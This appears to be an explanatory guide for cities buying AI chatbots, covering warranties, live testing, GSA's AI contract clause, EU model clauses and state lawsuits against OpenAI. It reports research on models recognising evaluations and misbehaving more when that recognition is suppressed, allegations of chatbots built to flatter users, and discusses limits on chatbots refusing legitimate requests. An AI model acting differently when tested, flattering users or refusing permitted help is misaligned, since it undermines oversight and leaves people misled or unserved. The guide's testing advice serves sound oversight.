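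Sometimes the buyer doesn't receive the version that did well in testing. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. Meta had labeled the first version experimental, but a buyer who saw only the ranking could easily have missed this. A sales demonstration can mislead in the same way if the vendor uses a more expensive model or documents it has tidied up.

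Even an unchanged product may do worse in longer conversations than the testers held. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. Task performance can also drop. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Average performance was 39% lower when the tasks came in pieces, as they do when many residents explain a housing problem.

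The last cause is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would with a real user. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. This shows that models can often spot a test, but not that they behave differently when they do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence on that. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, misbehavior increased somewhat in some tests.

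Whether a chatbot recognizes a test probably matters little for factual questions, because recognizing the test doesn't help a city's chatbot give the correct appeal deadline. It matters more for flattery and for requests the chatbot should refuse. The city can make its test harder to recognize by using real help desk messages, and it can compare the test results with a sample of real conversations after launch.

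### Terms that match the causes

| What may change | Term to agree before signing | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | A named version, advance notice and a trial of the replacement | The city can test the new model while the old one is still running |
| The vendor edits instructions or filters | A list of settings, and city approval of planned changes | The city knows which changes call for a retest |
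| The delivered product differs from the demonstration | A repeat of the acceptance test before the first payment | The city pays only for a product that has passed |
| Conversations run longer than in the test | A warranty that states the length it covers, and access to records | The city can see how long real conversations last and test at that length |
| The model recognizes tests | A right to test the live product without warning | Test messages arrive among ordinary ones |
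| The product fails despite all this | Incident reports, and a right to suspend or leave | The city can limit the harm and find another product |

A warranty is a promise in the contract that something is true, with consequences if it isn't. The promise needs to be in the contract because many contracts have an "entire agreement" clause, which can prevent a buyer from relying on anything the vendor said in a brochure or demonstration. AI vendors' standard terms also often say that the product is supplied "as is", meaning the vendor promises very little about how well it works. A vendor that advertises 99.9% safety but offers an "as is" contract should have to explain why the contract doesn't promise what the advertising claims.

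Notice of a change is much more useful if the buyer also gets time to test. Zava argues that a buyer should know when the evaluation period starts and how its staff can access the new model while the old one is still available. The buyer should have its test cases ready beforehand, since writing them could easily take up a 15-day evaluation period.

Some changes will come without notice, because the vendor may not know about them. To detect these, the city could ask the chatbot 50 questions each week that it has previously answered correctly. If a change made the chatbot wrong on 10% of such questions, the chance of all 50 answers still being right would be about 0.5%, but with an error rate of 1% it would be about 61%. A small weekly check can therefore catch a serious fault quickly, but the city would still need to repeat the full test now and then to look for smaller ones.

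Records help the city find the cause of a failure. For each conversation, the vendor should keep the transcript, the product version, the documents the product retrieved and any filter decisions. If a resident gets the wrong deadline, staff can see whether the chatbot used an old web page or misread the right one. The contract should limit who can read the records and how long the vendor keeps them, because they will contain residents' private problems.

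An incident clause has to define which events the vendor must report. Many contracts cover only security breaches, so a vendor might have to report a stolen password within three days but not a chatbot reply that encouraged someone to skip their medication. The city's definition should also include dangerous replies, repeated factual errors and failures to pass a resident on to a person.

The right to end the contract is of little use if the city has nothing to replace the chatbot with. Staff may leave a faulty chatbot running because switching it off seems worse. The city should therefore be able to export its documents and conversation records in a standard format and should keep a simple alternative ready, such as a page of links and a phone number.

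### A sample warranty for the city chatbot

The warranty below uses the limits from the city's earlier test plan. The figures and deadlines are examples, and the city's lawyer would need to adapt them to local law.

> (1) The vendor will supply version 3.1 of the chatbot, with the language model, instructions, documents, filters and settings listed in Schedule A. (2) In text conversations of up to ten turns, in English or Spanish, the chatbot will contradict the city's published rules on housing, benefits or permits in no more than 1 conversation in 200. It will refuse or fail to help with no more than 1 legitimate request in 20. (3) The city may test the live chatbot at any time, without warning, using 600 new questions. City staff will grade the answers by Schedule B and show the vendor every answer they fail. If staff find four to six contradictions of the city's rules, the vendor will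 explain them within ten days and the city may test again. If they find seven or more, the vendor has broken this warranty. (4) When a resident mentions suicide or violence at home, the chatbot will give a crisis line, offer a person to talk to and give no dangerous advice. After any failure, the city may switch off the chatbot until the vendor fixes the fault and the chatbot passes a new test. (5) The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any planned change to Schedule A and let the city test the new version beside the old one. The change will go live only after the city accepts it. The vendor may make an urgent safety fix at once if it tells the city within 24 hours. (6) The vendor will report any dangerous reply within 24 hours of learning of it, and provide the transcript, version and settings. (7) The city may suspend the chatbot at any time, and will not pay for days when a broken warranty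 keeps it switched off. If the vendor has not fixed the fault within 30 days, the city may end the contract without a fee and take its data. (8) These promises apply even if the vendor's standard or online terms differ.

The third paragraph has two thresholds because a test result depends partly on chance. A product that is wrong exactly 1 time in 200 meets the promised limit, but it would still make four or more errors in 600 questions about 35% of the time. It would make seven or more only 3% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a breach at that level. The drawback of the higher threshold is that a product that is wrong 1% of the time would reach it in only 39% of tests, though it would reach four errors in 85%. A product that is wrong 2% of the time would reach seven errors in about 96% of tests.

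Because of the limit on refusals, the vendor cannot meet the accuracy promise by making the chatbot answer almost nothing. The vendor could reasonably ask for its own exception for answers that accurately repeat a mistake on the city's website.

A vendor may also object, correctly, that nobody can guarantee a safe reply to every message from a suicidal resident. The fourth paragraph therefore lets the city switch the chatbot off after a failure but sets no fine. A vendor that refuses even this term is asking the city to keep running the chatbot after it has given a dangerous reply.

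### The US government's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, has spent much of 2026 working on an AI contract clause, 552.239-7001. The clause covers several of the same problems, and a city can read how vendors reacted to each version.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated tests of a system at any time, with its own questions and in the same set-up federal staff used. The contractor had to provide the tools for testing the live system. The government didn't have to disclose its test data or methods, so a vendor would have found it hard to tune its product to the questions. But a vendor accused of failing might also have been unable to check whether the test was sound.

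The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The government presumably didn't want a company's own rules to limit lawful work by federal staff. Such a term could be dangerous for a public chatbot, because an instruction not to discuss suicide methods may be a company policy. The draft didn't require vendors to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have remained, but vendors might have had to remove a filter or system prompt that enforced the same policy.

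GSA published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped the ban on refusals and limited the government's license to the purposes in each contract. It kept the government's right to test at any time without warning. The government could still keep its test methods secret unless it took action against a contractor for biased AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that a contractor would be liable for the cost of shutting a system down only if it failed to fix the problem after written notice.

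That is a good compromise for a city to copy. The city can keep its questions secret until the test, then show the vendor the failed transcripts before imposing any penalty.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | At any time | At any time | Right kept, with the contractor's "best efforts" to provide tools |
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | The contractor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" |
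| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Shutdown costs after termination for cause | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

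Agencies can now use the clause, but it isn't yet a permanent regulation. GSA issued it at the end of September as a "class deviation", an approved departure from its existing rules, and it took effect on October 19. Will explains that it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments. GSA had left the clause out of a June update to its largest set of supplier contracts because of industry feedback, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32*. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to include it in the update scheduled for November 6. Contracting officers may add it to older contracts but don't have to.

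According to Zava, the final version requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. The government can also ask for a record of which sources the system retrieved and which model handled a request, to the extent that the system records them. The clause describes this record as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it should still be enough to show that a chatbot used an outdated web page.

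The clause is less useful for catching harmful changes early. When the contractor identifies a change that materially weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, it must report the change within seven calendar days. If the contractor takes a month to notice the change, the government may not hear about it for five weeks. The city's warranty avoids this delay for planned changes by requiring notice beforehand, and its weekly check may find some unplanned ones.

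Incident-reporting terms may also miss bad answers. The March draft required reports within 72 hours but used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which generally wouldn't cover a wrong or dangerous answer. Wiley reports that the final clause requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause itself. A single bad reply might not count as a material violation, so a city should list the kinds of replies it wants reported.

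The final clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. Cities should copy this clause too, because otherwise an employee who clicks "I agree" after an update might weaken a promise the city's lawyers negotiated.

The final text mostly relieved critics of the drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the text a significant improvement but warned that an administration could still interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly to push a political agenda. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" because nobody knows exactly what the phrase covers. A city can avoid this problem by attaching its grading rules to the contract, so that the vendor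 knows what will count as a failure even if it doesn't know the test questions.

### The EU model clauses and IEEE 3119

European public buyers can use the *EU model contractual AI clauses*, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter version for other systems. The lighter version would suit most chatbots that only explain public services.

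The clauses turn much of the EU's AI Act into a supplier's promises to its customer. In the full version, these cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A buyer can therefore use the contract to demand documents that only a regulator might otherwise have a legal right to see. The full version also provides for audits of the supplier.

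However, the clauses are an attachment to a contract and deliberately leave out acceptance, payment, delivery dates and liability. A city that used them without adding these terms could have to pay for a well-documented chatbot that failed its test. The buyer and supplier also have to fill in the required level of accuracy themselves. GSA's clause is more useful on testing a live product and replacing a model, while the EU clauses are more thorough about how the supplier built the product. A European city could add a warranty like the one above to the EU clauses.

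IEEE 3119-2025 is a standard for buying AI from the engineering association IEEE. It covers how public buyers define the problem, evaluate the vendor and its product, negotiate the contract and monitor the vendor's performance afterward. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for a housing chatbot, so following it would not show that a product is safe. It would help most in a city where one department tests the product, another negotiates the contract and nobody makes sure that the lawyers know the test limits.

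### When a reseller promises more than its developer

Many chatbot vendors can't control the model they depend on. A small vendor may sincerely promise the city 30 days' notice of any change but be unable to keep that promise, because its own contract lets the model's developer update the model at any time.

GSA ran into this problem throughout its drafting. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) write in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft would have imposed duties on companies "who may not be party to the prime contract". Pullin and colleagues point out that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer's only contract with the vendor may be a public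 license.

GSA accepted in its final clause that a contractor can't stop a developer from retiring a model. According to Zava, if another company controls the retirement, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Sonnet 4.5, which might leave the city little time to test a replacement. A vendor that received the notice on September 30 and took the full five business days to pass it on would have told its customers on October 7, leaving 54 days. The city's four-week test would use 28 of them. If the vendor first needed two weeks to adapt its instructions to the new model, only 12 days would remain for fixing faults and retesting. The city should therefore ask the vendor to forward the developer's notice on the day it arrives, and have a plan for running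 without the chatbot if the replacement fails.

Asking resellers for promises about results also helps. A reseller can't promise that OpenAI will keep a model available, but it can promise that the city's chatbot will contradict the housing rules in no more than 1 conversation in 200, whichever model is behind it. If a new model makes the chatbot worse, the reseller can change its instructions, switch to another developer or let the city end the contract. It is reasonable for the reseller to bear this risk because it knew about the risk when it chose its supplier.

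The value of such a promise depends on the company that makes it. Many software contracts limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees, which may be far less than the harm, and a small company may not be able to pay even that. Before signing, the city can ask to see the developer's terms on changes and retirement, the reseller's insurance, and test results for at least one backup model. It can also pay monthly instead of a year in advance, because withholding a payment is much easier than getting a refund.

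### Misleading safety claims and consumer law

A false safety claim may also break consumer protection law. US states generally prohibit deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without a contract with the company. In many states, the attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to mislead people about something important, but doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive them. Companies often reply that a word like "safe" is only general praise. This defense is harder to use for a figure that someone can check, such as the error rate at issue in Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies.

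On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. The states allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others.

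No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it will keep strengthening its safeguards. These features don't settle whether the company's earlier statements were misleading, which would depend on what it said, what it knew and how the product behaved at the time.

*Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (Associated Press, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the states are relying on their consumer protection laws. The suits seek civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. They go well beyond advertising, and some ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

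Other states are preparing to bring more cases. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws and protect residents from harms caused by new technology, according to Crowell & Moring.

A state lawsuit would be a slow and uncertain remedy for a city with a faulty chatbot. The attorney general decides whether to sue, and any penalties would probably go to the state. If the state won, a court might order changes to the model behind the chatbot, and the city would then have to test the chatbot again.

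A buyer's own right to sue under these laws varies by state, because some states protect only people who buy for personal use. Texas law also covers businesses with assets below $25 million and public bodies such as cities. Whichever law applies, the buyer will need to prove what the vendor said, so it should keep dated copies of the vendor's web pages, bid and emails, and record the sales demonstration if the vendor agrees.
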